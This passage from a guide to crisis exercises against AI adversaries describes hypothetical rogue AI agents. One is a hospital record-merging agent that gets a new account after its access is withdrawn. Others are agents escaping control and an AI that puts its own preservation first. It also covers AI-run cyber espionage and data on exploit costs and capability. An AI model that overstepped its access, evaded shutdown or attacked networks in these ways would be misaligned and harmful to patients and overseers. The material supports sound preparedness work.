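Brian David Johnson, a futurist formerly at the chip maker Intel, developed threatcasting as a method for identifying actions to take. A group imagines a threat about ten years away, then works backwards to the present. Johnson has used the method with the Army Cyber Institute at the US Military Academy. He, Natalie Vanatta and colleagues applied it to AI in *The New Dogs of War* (2017), well before today's kind of AI agents existed.

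The work is usually done in a workshop lasting a day or two, with participants from the armed forces, companies and universities. Specialists first brief them on technology, economics and social change. Small groups then combine findings from different briefings, often chosen at random so that they consider combinations they would not have picked. Each group invents a person in a particular place and describes how that person experiences the threat. The group then works back from that moment and lists two kinds of event, called gates and flags. Gates are steps defenders could take to prevent the threat or recover from it. Flags are events outside defenders' control that would warn them the threat was coming. Afterwards, the researchers read all the groups' stories together and look for patterns.

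Suppose a group imagines an ambulance dispatcher in 2036 who finds that half the callers on a Saturday night are machines, each describing a convincing emergency. A gate might be an agreement with telephone companies on how to verify a caller. A flag might be the first hoax of this kind against another emergency service.

In an exercise, the dispatcher's Saturday night becomes the opening inject, and the flag becomes a news report that the players received earlier and may have ignored. In the discussion afterwards, the facilitator asks which of the gates the service has passed. The planner has to decide how much of the ten years to keep. If the necessary technology already exists, the scenario can be set next Saturday, which also addresses French officials' complaint about remote dates.

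Threatcasting groups are still guessing, and a list of flags can make them too confident that they would get a warning. The British health department had some warning from MERS and from an exercise about it, but did little in response.

### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. The method starts from the plan instead of the threat. They set it out in a 1993 report, and Dewar expanded it into a book in 2002. The review of past exercises described earlier identifies assumptions whose failure nobody has rehearsed. Planners can use Dewar's method to decide what to do with one of these assumptions, and the people who wrote the plan can do most of the work.

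They take five steps, which a hospital could apply to its plan for losing patient records:

1. Find the assumptions on which the plan depends. An assumption is "load-bearing", in Dewar's term, if the hospital would have to change the plan substantially were it false. One might be that the software supplier will restore the records within a day.
2. Decide which of these could fail during the life of the plan, and how. The supplier could be dealing with two hundred other hospitals.
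3. Choose signposts, which are signs that the assumption is weakening. The supplier might be taking on customers without hiring engineers.
4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep the assumption true, such as a contract that reserves an engineer for the hospital.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as training the hospital's own staff to restore the records.

To make an exercise, the planner has the assumption fail and tests whether the hedging action works. One suitable format is the "brain games" used by the French chief of defence staff, which Fayet and Férey describe. In these games, about twenty officers and outside experts act as governments for less than three hours. An October 2022 game was set in a Middle East after an American withdrawal, and former ambassadors played the leaders of countries where they had served. Fayet and Férey add that the format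 is too short to deal with complex problems or test several hypotheses.

Assumption-based planning takes few resources, and sponsors can't easily dismiss its threats as fantasy because every one comes from their own plan. For the same reason, it identifies only failures, such as a supplier who doesn't answer. It doesn't establish who or what caused a failure or what happens next, and an exercise with an adversary needs both.

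### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised morphological analysis to find possibilities that specialists overlook because they never put certain features together. In the 1940s he applied it to jet engines, listing an engine's main features and the values each could take, then examining every combination. Tom Ritchey and colleagues at Sweden's defence research agency revived the method for policy problems in the 1990s and added software to handle the many combinations. A small group of specialists does the work with a facilitator.

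For an AI threat to a hospital, a group might produce this table:

| Feature | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the AI system | Criminal gang | Foreign state | Hospital employee | Software supplier |
| What it is working towards | Ransom payment | Disruption | Copying patient records | Finishing a routine task |
| Human control | A person approves each move | A person checks once a day | A person looks only after a complaint | Nobody can stop it |
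| Adversary cycle | One second | One minute | One hour | Half a day |
| What it does when blocked | Gives up | Repeats the move | Finds another route | Hides its next moves from everyone |

Choosing one value from each row gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations, too many to discuss individually, so the group looks for pairs of values that cannot occur together. There are ten ways to pair the rows and sixteen pairs of values in each, or 160 pairs in total. Judging them at a minute each takes under three hours.

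The group strikes out six pairs:

- A criminal gang or a foreign state would not have started the system to finish a routine hospital task. This removes two pairs.
- No person can approve a move every second.
- A system cannot hide its next moves from everyone if a person approves each one.
- If nobody can stop the system, it cannot be one that gives up when blocked or just repeats the blocked move, since a block would then stop it. This removes two more pairs.

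Striking a pair removes every combination that contains it. In the first two rows, 14 of the 16 pairs remain, and in the last three rows, 49 of the 64 possible triples remain. No struck pair links the first two rows to the last three, so 14 × 49 = 686 combinations remain in total. Striking the six pairs has removed about a third of the combinations. Ritchey reports much larger reductions, of 90% or even 99%, from bigger tables with more constraints.

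The group must take care not to mistake an unfamiliar combination for an impossible one. Ritchey separates logical contradictions and conflicts with known facts from judgements about what is acceptable or proper. The group should keep "software supplier" with "ransom payment", for example, because one of the supplier's engineers might extort money from customers, even if someone objects that respectable companies don't.

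Next, the group looks for combinations unlike anything the hospital has rehearsed. In its usual ransomware exercise, a criminal gang wants a payment, approves each move, reconsiders about twice a day and gives up once the file server is disconnected. Of the 686 combinations, 192 differ from this exercise in every row. The planner has already decided to break two of the assumptions that past exercises shared: that the attacker's motive is readable and that a fix keeps working. The group therefore keeps only the combinations in which the system is finishing a routine task and finds another route when blocked. That leaves 18, which is few enough to read aloud.

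The group picks one of these. The software supplier started the system, which is finishing a routine task. A person checks it once a day, its adversary cycle is one minute, and it finds another route when blocked. This becomes an outline:

*The company that maintains the hospital's patient records has set an AI agent to merge duplicate entries by Friday. An engineer reads its log every evening at six. On Monday at 07:40 a pharmacist notices that a patient's penicillin allergy has disappeared, because the agent has merged her record with that of another woman of the same name. The head of IT withdraws the agent's account. The agent, which may request accounts as part of its job, obtains another and continues. The supplier's help desk reports that the work is on schedule. By mid-morning, two other hospitals have rung with the same problem.*

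If the hospital again takes two hours to respond, the agent will have completed 120 cycles by then. At ten merges a cycle, it will have altered the records of at least 1,200 patients. The managers have to decide whether to shut down the whole system and work on paper, even though most of the records are still correct and doctors need them.

At 07:40 a sceptical player could reasonably call this a faulty program, but a faulty program would have stopped when it lost its account. The planner should use a separate inject to reveal that this one kept running, because the players' usual response fails at that point and the evaluator will want to see how long they take to notice.

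Like the list of shared assumptions, the table contains only what the people who write it think of. If nobody had written "finishing a routine task", combining entries could not have produced this scenario, so a novelist or another outsider may be most useful when the entries are being written. The table also gives no probabilities, so passing the check shows only that a combination is possible.

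### A Canadian use on AI threats

A recent Canadian project on AI used a similar combination of uncertainties. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the project's three uncertainties: how fast AI would improve by 2030, on five paths from a stall to exponential growth; how reliably people could control it; and whether many developers, a few close competitors or a single leader would be at the front.

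Even if control is only "high" or "low", these variables give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. The workshop considered five, chosen to bring out risks that governments had largely neglected. In the mildest, AI stalls at about its current level. In the most severe, one or more systems far more capable than people escape human control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted the scenario descriptions from a background paper that participants had received beforehand, so the workshop explored scenarios more than it invented them.

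The five scenarios describe the state of the world in 2030, but an exercise needs an event. The "Rogue" superintelligence scenario, for example, leaves out details a control cell needs, such as what happens on Monday morning and who notices it. A planner could use one of the five as background and then either build the incident from a table like the hospital's or borrow one of RAND's AI crisis scenarios. The workshop produced policy recommendations, including international cooperation to prevent uncontrollable systems, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota call their findings preliminary and do not report that any government changed a plan.

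### The record on plans and predictions

No published study appears to have tested whether organisations that used these methods handled later surprises better than organisations that did not. Such a study would be hard to do because surprises are rare, the best scenarios may be secret, and prevented threats leave little trace.

Examples of fiction that came true are weak evidence, because there are thousands of novels and people remember the ones that got something right. Fiction can also make officials aware of a threat without leading to preparations against it. Tom Clancy ended a 1994 thriller with an airliner crashing into the US Capitol, and Richard Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he owed his awareness of such attacks more to Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. The idea had therefore reached the White House through fiction, yet the air defences still had no practised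 response to it in 2001. Readers of Singer and Cole's novel *Ghost Fleet* sometimes mention that the Pentagon named a programme of uncrewed ships Ghost Fleet Overlord. However, sailors had long used "ghost fleet" for laid-up ships, and a shared name would not show that the novel had changed the programme.

The clearest policy change that Fayet and Férey report followed Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise with real attacks. Specialists from the US National Security Agency broke into the Defense Department's networks within four days, and a presidential directive the following year included cyberattacks among the threats to prepare for. The break-in was hard for officials to dispute, unlike a story, whose plausibility they can debate for years. A planner can make an unfamiliar threat more convincing by testing one small part of it for real before the exercise. For example, the hospital's IT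 staff could withdraw a software agent's account on a test system and see whether the agent can obtain another.

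## Writing an AI adversary with unfamiliar aims and behaviour

The planner has so far only outlined the hospital's record-merging agent. Before the exercise can run, the planner must decide how the agent will behave once the managers start to resist it, and criminals and hostile states are poor models for that. Designers of a few recent exercises have faced the same problem, and RAND has described one of its own exercises in detail.

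### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it is commonly taken to mean AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios in the series' first year or so. Each session lasts two hours and requires no preparation from the players, so RAND can repeat it with many groups.

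*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which the adversary is an AI. The runs took place over two months from spring 2025, each with 11 to 14 players. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet members who advise the president in a security crisis, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

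In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from the rest of the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn begins a week later in game time, after investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

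Players in every run argued first about who was behind the attack, because their policy towards China depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

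Players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever the culprit was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Players were much less sure how to carry them out. They doubted that the government could shut down machines on a large scale. They also had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead.

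In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players also asked about the AI's motivations and psychology, partly so they could try to communicate with it.

All four groups recommended measures that required coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one raised the possibility that the agents had already compromised the telecommunications needed for that coordination. Most groups may not think of this problem themselves, so a planner who wants players to face it should write it into an inject, such as a call to Beijing that does not connect.

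Attribution is also slow when the adversary is human. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which the Chinese government exploited American anger about AI and then attacked AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to establish responsibility in time to act. The demand for a psychological account of the adversary is more specific to AI adversaries. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China announces a crash programme to build AGI and an American company asks Washington for support. Players disagreed about how much time they had and what the winner would gain, but China and the company both had motives that a politician would recognise.

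The four Robot Insurgency runs are weak evidence of how a government would behave. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and analysts heavily outnumbered officials in three of the runs. The players in the fourth were all current or former officials, but Smith and colleagues do not separate the officials' views from the analysts'. They worked from notes of the discussions, so they list what players said they would need but do not measure whether it would have helped. They also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

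Later work deals with some of these limits. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, used the same format with fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, though it too collects what players believed they would need. As a better test, Smith and colleagues propose giving future players some of the missing capabilities and seeing whether they cope better.

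### Who plays the AI

In Robot Insurgency, nobody played the AI. The designers fixed the agents' actions in advance, so the agents had spread by the second turn whatever the players chose in the first. A fixed script keeps runs comparable and needs no extra staff, but the adversary can't adapt to the players. It can also hide gaps in the writing. If the adversary is silent and its motives are unknown, the scenario writer doesn't have to decide its aims, and players will supply motives that no later event contradicts.

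In Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, the standard design has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. No team plays the AI. If a team builds a very advanced system, the facilitator rules on how safe it is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, acknowledges that facilitators varied slightly in how they did this. A company that neglected safety might therefore meet disaster under one facilitator and avoid it under another, and its players would not know how far the outcome reflected the facilitator's judgement rather than anything about AI.

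In an earlier paper on the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) noted that outcomes in the first, unstructured version depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". After each game, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts, and players recorded where they disagreed with the rulings. Any exercise with an improvised AI should do the same as a partial remedy.

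The AI Futures Project, which published the forecast *AI 2027*, has a human play the AI in its tabletop exercise. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice for one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the other roles as the US government, a leading AI company, China, and the press and public. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months of the scenario.

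In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in one of these sessions. He began by rolling dice to determine its values, which gave him an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over what was right for humanity. Using dice is a good idea because it stops the player from picking a villain for the sake of a better story, and the other players can't guess the AI's values from what they know of the person playing it.

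A human playing the AI can bargain, lie and change plans, which a script cannot. But Adler concedes that his plans were probably all worse than a superintelligence's would be. A human player is also likely to bring human habits, such as impatience or a wish to win before the session ends. The player can hold only one conversation at a time, while the AI might hold thousands, so the game understates how much the AI could do at once.

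*The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a game with the opposite arrangement. The players jointly act as a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, and the game master plays the humans who oppose it. The game could serve as a red-cell session in which a few of the planner's colleagues play the hospital's agent for an afternoon and the control cell lists the moves they find.

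The last option is to have an AI system play the AI adversary. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for developers, proposed an online version of the AI Futures game in which language models could play the other characters without a facilitator. A model can deal with many players at once, but it has learned about rogue AIs partly from fiction. Researchers can test how well it plays an adversary, but players may mistake its performance for a sample of what a real rogue system would do.

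For most organisations, the best choice to play the AI is probably a member of the control cell working from a written brief. The brief fixes the AI's aims and limits before play begins, which keeps different runs roughly comparable. The person can still respond to what the players do.

### Six decisions for the brief

The writer should first decide what the AI is trying to do. "Take over the world" is too vague for the control cell to work out what the AI does at a given moment. A task or a score that somebody might have set is much easier to work from. *The Treacherous Turn is finished* describes a setting for the role-playing game in which the AI has to maximise a score based on expressions of human happiness. Players who don't know about the score might see the AI comfort some people and deceive others, and struggle to find a pattern. Real aims can be just as unexpected. The AI agents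 that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a test was scored.

The scenario writer next decides what the AI can reach. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations examine an AI system's affordances, which are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its permissions, which are what people have authorised it to do with them. As a safety precaution, the paper suggests considering every action that an affordance could make possible. A scenario writer can use those same actions as moves for the AI. For instance, an agent that can send email to book appointments can also email a nurse to ask for her password.

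The writer must then decide what the AI cannot do. Many players in Robot Insurgency concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so widely. That is a legitimate result for an exploratory exercise, but it gives players nothing to practise. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. It also argues that even a superintelligent system could not get round basic physical and mathematical limits. The brief should include at least one limit that players can discover and use, and the control cell must respect it even if players discover it in the first ten minutes.

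The fourth decision is what players can observe. They should see only what they would see in reality, usually the effects of the AI's actions and any records other organisations agree to share. The government in RAND's scenario would have had to rely on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Evidence about an AI may also mislead. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no consensus on the best warning signs and that models may behave differently when tested. A clean test report is therefore a fair inject even when the AI is dangerous. One early role-play run by Avin and colleagues ended with news that AGI existed and that sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

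Fifth, the writer chooses when players learn that the adversary is an AI. An early announcement leaves more time to practise the response, while a late one tests whether players can work it out. In Robot Insurgency, players learned this for certain between turns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington in which players had to make decisions using ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, mixed with signs of foreign interference. Anyone invited to an exercise on AGI will suspect an AI before reading the first inject, so an exercise meant to test recognition should look like an ordinary cyber exercise until it starts.

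Finally, the writer decides whether the AI answers players' messages. Many AI agents are built on language models and can reply, so the writer needs a reason for any silence, such as players having no channel to the AI or a reply not helping its task. If it answers, the brief should state when it tells the truth. An accurate reply can unsettle players more than a threat, because it gives them nothing to bargain over.

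For the hospital, the finished brief might look like this:

| Decision | The hospital's agent |
|---|---|
| Aim | Merge all duplicate patient entries by Friday |
| Reach | Can change patient records at every hospital the supplier serves, and can request accounts |
| Limits | Runs only in the supplier's data centre, and cannot alter paper notes or the backup in the hospital safe |
| What players observe | Complaints from wards and the pharmacy, the hospital's own account logs, and the help desk's assurance that work is on schedule |
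| When they learn it is an AI | As soon as they ask the supplier who is requesting the accounts, or at noon if they don't ask |
| Whether it answers | Reports its progress truthfully and asks for its access back, but stops only for the supplier's engineer |

With this brief, a colleague in the control cell can improvise for a morning. If the head of IT writes to the agent demanding that it stop, the colleague replies as the agent that 61% of the duplicates are done and that the missing access is causing delays. The managers then have to find the engineer, which they could have done at 07:40 if they had known there was one.

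### Varying the severity

Frameworks for responding to loss of control can help a planner make the same adversary milder or worse. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research rate scenarios by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. They use these two scales to define three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction.

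A planner can change persistence and severity separately. In the mildest version of the hospital scenario, the agent works on one hospital's records and stops when it loses its second account. To raise persistence, the planner lets it obtain a third and fourth account but still limits it to that hospital. To raise severity instead, the planner has the agent corrupt records at two hundred hospitals but stop after one call to the supplier. The exercise then mostly tests how the hospitals repair the damage together.

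Gruetzemacher's framework covers only catastrophes, in which people could regain control at extreme cost or not at all. He separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which might arise when many agents interact too fast for anyone to supervise. For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs prepared in advance, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases he recommends steps that officials authorise and escalate. He grades both by severity:

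| Class | Measures against an adversarial AI | Measures in an accidental case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, confinement of programs to closed environments, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks into separate parts |
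| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries |

Planners can use the table in reverse by choosing the measure they want players to consider, then writing an incident serious enough to justify it. Players should decide when the incident has become an emergency, since Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for this.

An agent like the hospital's, which gets round a block only to meet a deadline, is harder to classify as adversarial or accidental. Gruetzemacher allows for such overlaps, and they make good exercise material because players must choose a response before they know which kind of case they face.

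He also warns that containing an adversarial AI does not end the incident. It may have left dormant copies on other devices, and if people restore the network without removing them, the crisis can start again. An exercise that stops when the players shut the systems down leaves out this risk. The planner could open the final turn with the systems already off and patients waiting, and ask the players who will decide that it is safe to turn the systems back on.

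The worst cases, in which regaining control is impossible, are unsuitable for practising a response because players have nothing useful to do. An exercise on such a case should start earlier, while some decision could still prevent the loss of control.

### The objection that these scenarios are too speculative

Sceptics can reasonably object to training people against an adversary that exists mainly in its designers' imagination. Players may learn habits that suit the designers' guesses and fail against anything else. False alarms also do harm. Stix and colleagues worry that calling lesser events "loss of control" could amount to crying wolf and lead people to dismiss the threat as remote and speculative. Girven himself calls AGI policy "still largely speculative".

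Smith and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that the effects of AGI could be very large but are so hard to foresee in detail that the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. They think policy will more likely develop through crises, and that governments can prepare for a crisis without knowing its exact form. They consider games useful for this because players' arguments help show which facts and relationships matter before anyone understands the problem well enough to model it. Peter Huang, who took part in the Washington exercise, said there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for its contingencies.

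Some rules already cover loss of control, so the claim that crises will come before policy is only partly right. Stix and colleagues list several, including a California law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. These mostly cover how AI developers should assess and report risks, and they would not help a cabinet decide which power station to disconnect.

Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real parties' decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. This is a good reason to have people play ministers and company directors, but little reason to trust anyone's portrayal of a rogue AI, because the experiments only tested people playing other people.

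Players' willingness to accept the premise is not strong evidence either, because at least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked on AI or were training to, and the organisers found many of their groups by word of mouth among people already interested in AI's risks. AI companies apparently take such scenarios seriously enough to rehearse them. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, relaying an Axios report, names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies working through cases in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or utilities. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's scenarios were "not treated as inevitable".

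The objection's importance depends on what an organisation learns from the exercise. A government that drilled its staff to use electromagnetic pulse weapons against a silent, factory-seizing AI would be training them on a guess. But RAND's players also asked for a list of infrastructure to disconnect first and for communications they could trust, and both would be useful against a human attacker. A planner can check each lesson by changing one invented feature of the adversary, such as its aim or its silence, and asking whether the lesson still holds. The organisation can reasonably train on a lesson that does. Otherwise, the planner should run the exercise again with a different AI before anyone writes the lesson into a plan.

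## Setting the adversary's speed, reach and skill from evidence

A written brief sets an AI adversary's goals and what it cannot do. The control cell also needs to know how fast the adversary moves, how many places it reaches and how hard a task it can complete. The planner could choose these values for the hospital's record-merging agent. But for an AI that attacks computer networks, companies and governments have published evidence from real attacks and tests, and a player who works in IT may have read it.

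The numbers fit on one page with six entries:

- **Adversary cycle:** how long one cycle lasts.
- **Simultaneous targets:** how many organisations it attacks, and how many it gets into.
- **Skill:** the hardest job it can finish, measured by the time a human expert would need.
- **Work done without humans:** which decisions have to wait for a person.
- **Running cost:** what an attack costs, and who pays.
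- **What makes it fail:** the mistakes it makes and the things it depends on.

The planner should write a source and date beside each number, or the word "guess" if it has no source. In the example below, the adversary is the gang from the hospital's usual ransomware exercise, but an AI agent now does most of the gang's work.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

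Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six decisions per campaign by Anthropic's estimate. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the results for two to ten minutes. Claude's mistakes slowed the group down. It reported having passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

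Outsiders have several reasons to doubt the details. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it cannot know how much the group did by other means. It named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders could use to search their own records for the same attacker. It inferred the 80 to 90% figure from the pace and volume of requests but did not show the calculation. Anthropic also sells AI and advised readers to use AI for defence.

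Anthropic's announcement also misstated the speed at first, giving a peak of thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. A planner who copied the first figure would have made the adversary hundreds of times too fast.

Later cases make the general picture more credible, though not the exact percentages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it does include indicators of compromise. Microsoft had already described part of one group's method in July. Anthropic says state services, criminal gangs and lone individuals now all work the way GTG-1002 did. But the company picked its most notable cases and says they are not typical, so a planner should not treat them as the average attack.

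### Adversary cycle

An adversary that makes several requests per second can still have a cycle of many minutes, because a single request may only read a file, while players notice larger steps, such as the loss of a server. Anthropic's sequence for GTG-1002 contains five such steps in one to four hours, an average of 12 to 48 minutes each. The 2026 cases are about as fast. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen access key to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

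Thirty minutes is therefore a reasonable central setting. It gives the adversary four cycles in the two hours the hospital needs to disconnect its server. The human gang's half-day cycle can serve as the low setting. None of these cases shows an attacker taking steps of this size every five minutes, so a five-minute high setting is a guess about the near future.

### Simultaneous targets

Published counts of targets measure different things. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations at roughly the same time. In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating one method with small adjustments. A Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations over a longer campaign. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

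The specification should separate attempts, successful entries and organisations affected through a supplier, because players experience them differently. A hospital that the gang tried and failed to enter can still lend beds, but one whose supplier was compromised may be unable to open its records, even if it did nothing wrong. The earlier scenario, in which two hundred hospitals share one supplier, is about the size of a real case.

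Most of these figures are totals for a whole campaign, so the number of organisations under attack in any one hour may be much lower. The number of AI agents doesn't show how many organisations are under attack, since the hundreds that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 all targeted that one company.

### Work done without humans

The control cell needs to know when the adversary has to wait for human approval, so a percentage is of little use to it. If a person must approve the theft of the patient database and that person is asleep, the hospital may gain a night to respond. A usable entry is "five approvals, ten minutes each, none between midnight and eight". The number and length of the approvals come from GTG-1002, and the overnight gap is invented.

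In most of Anthropic's 2026 cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen, but AI agents did nearly all the work in the theft from the software provider's customers. An adversary that needs no human approval after launch is a reasonable high setting for autonomy.

### Skill

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It measures a model's skill by the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

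AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, and leaving out any one model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. AISI could not tell whether the two models' results were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

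The measure has clear weaknesses. It includes only six long tasks, and AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the whole task set, relying on estimates for the rest. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task to keep the results comparable, which understates what the models can do.

A newer test is closer to a real attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, unlike The Last Ones, AISI's earlier, weakly defended network. Two OpenAI models took control of the new network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no person or AI responded to the attack,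 and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A hospital that still runs old equipment should not assume its network would do better than the simulated one.

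Most misuse is far less advanced. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of Anthropic's data, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The most common use, found in 67.3% of the accounts, was making tools such as malware. A realistic low setting is a person who directs the attack and uses AI to help with tools. In the central setting, the AI agent can complete a task on a weakly defended network that would take an expert a working day. In the high setting, the agent works out its own route through a well-defended network.

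### Running cost

Anthropic's researchers have published the cost of using an AI model to produce exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to take control of a machine. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Mythos Preview on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had recently repaired. The model produced working exploits for eight of them at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. In a similar test on part of the Firefox browser, it produced its first exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker in a real campaign also has to find targets and avoid detection.

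The planner should estimate the cost of finding unknown flaws from the whole search, not just the run that finds the most serious one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes running the model about a thousand times on one operating system for just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

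These costs did not at first apply to ordinary criminals, because Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations (Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, 2026). In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within six to twelve months (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*).

Attacks cost even less in AISI's December test, where the median successful attack cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At the higher price, attacking two hundred hospitals would cost about $86,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. But real hospitals would have people responding, and failed attempts also cost money.

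Some attackers pay nothing for the AI they use. One of the activists in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys to other people's AI accounts, and ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. A good inject based on these cases would have the hospital's finance office ask why the bill from its AI supplier has risen tenfold since Friday.

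### What makes it fail

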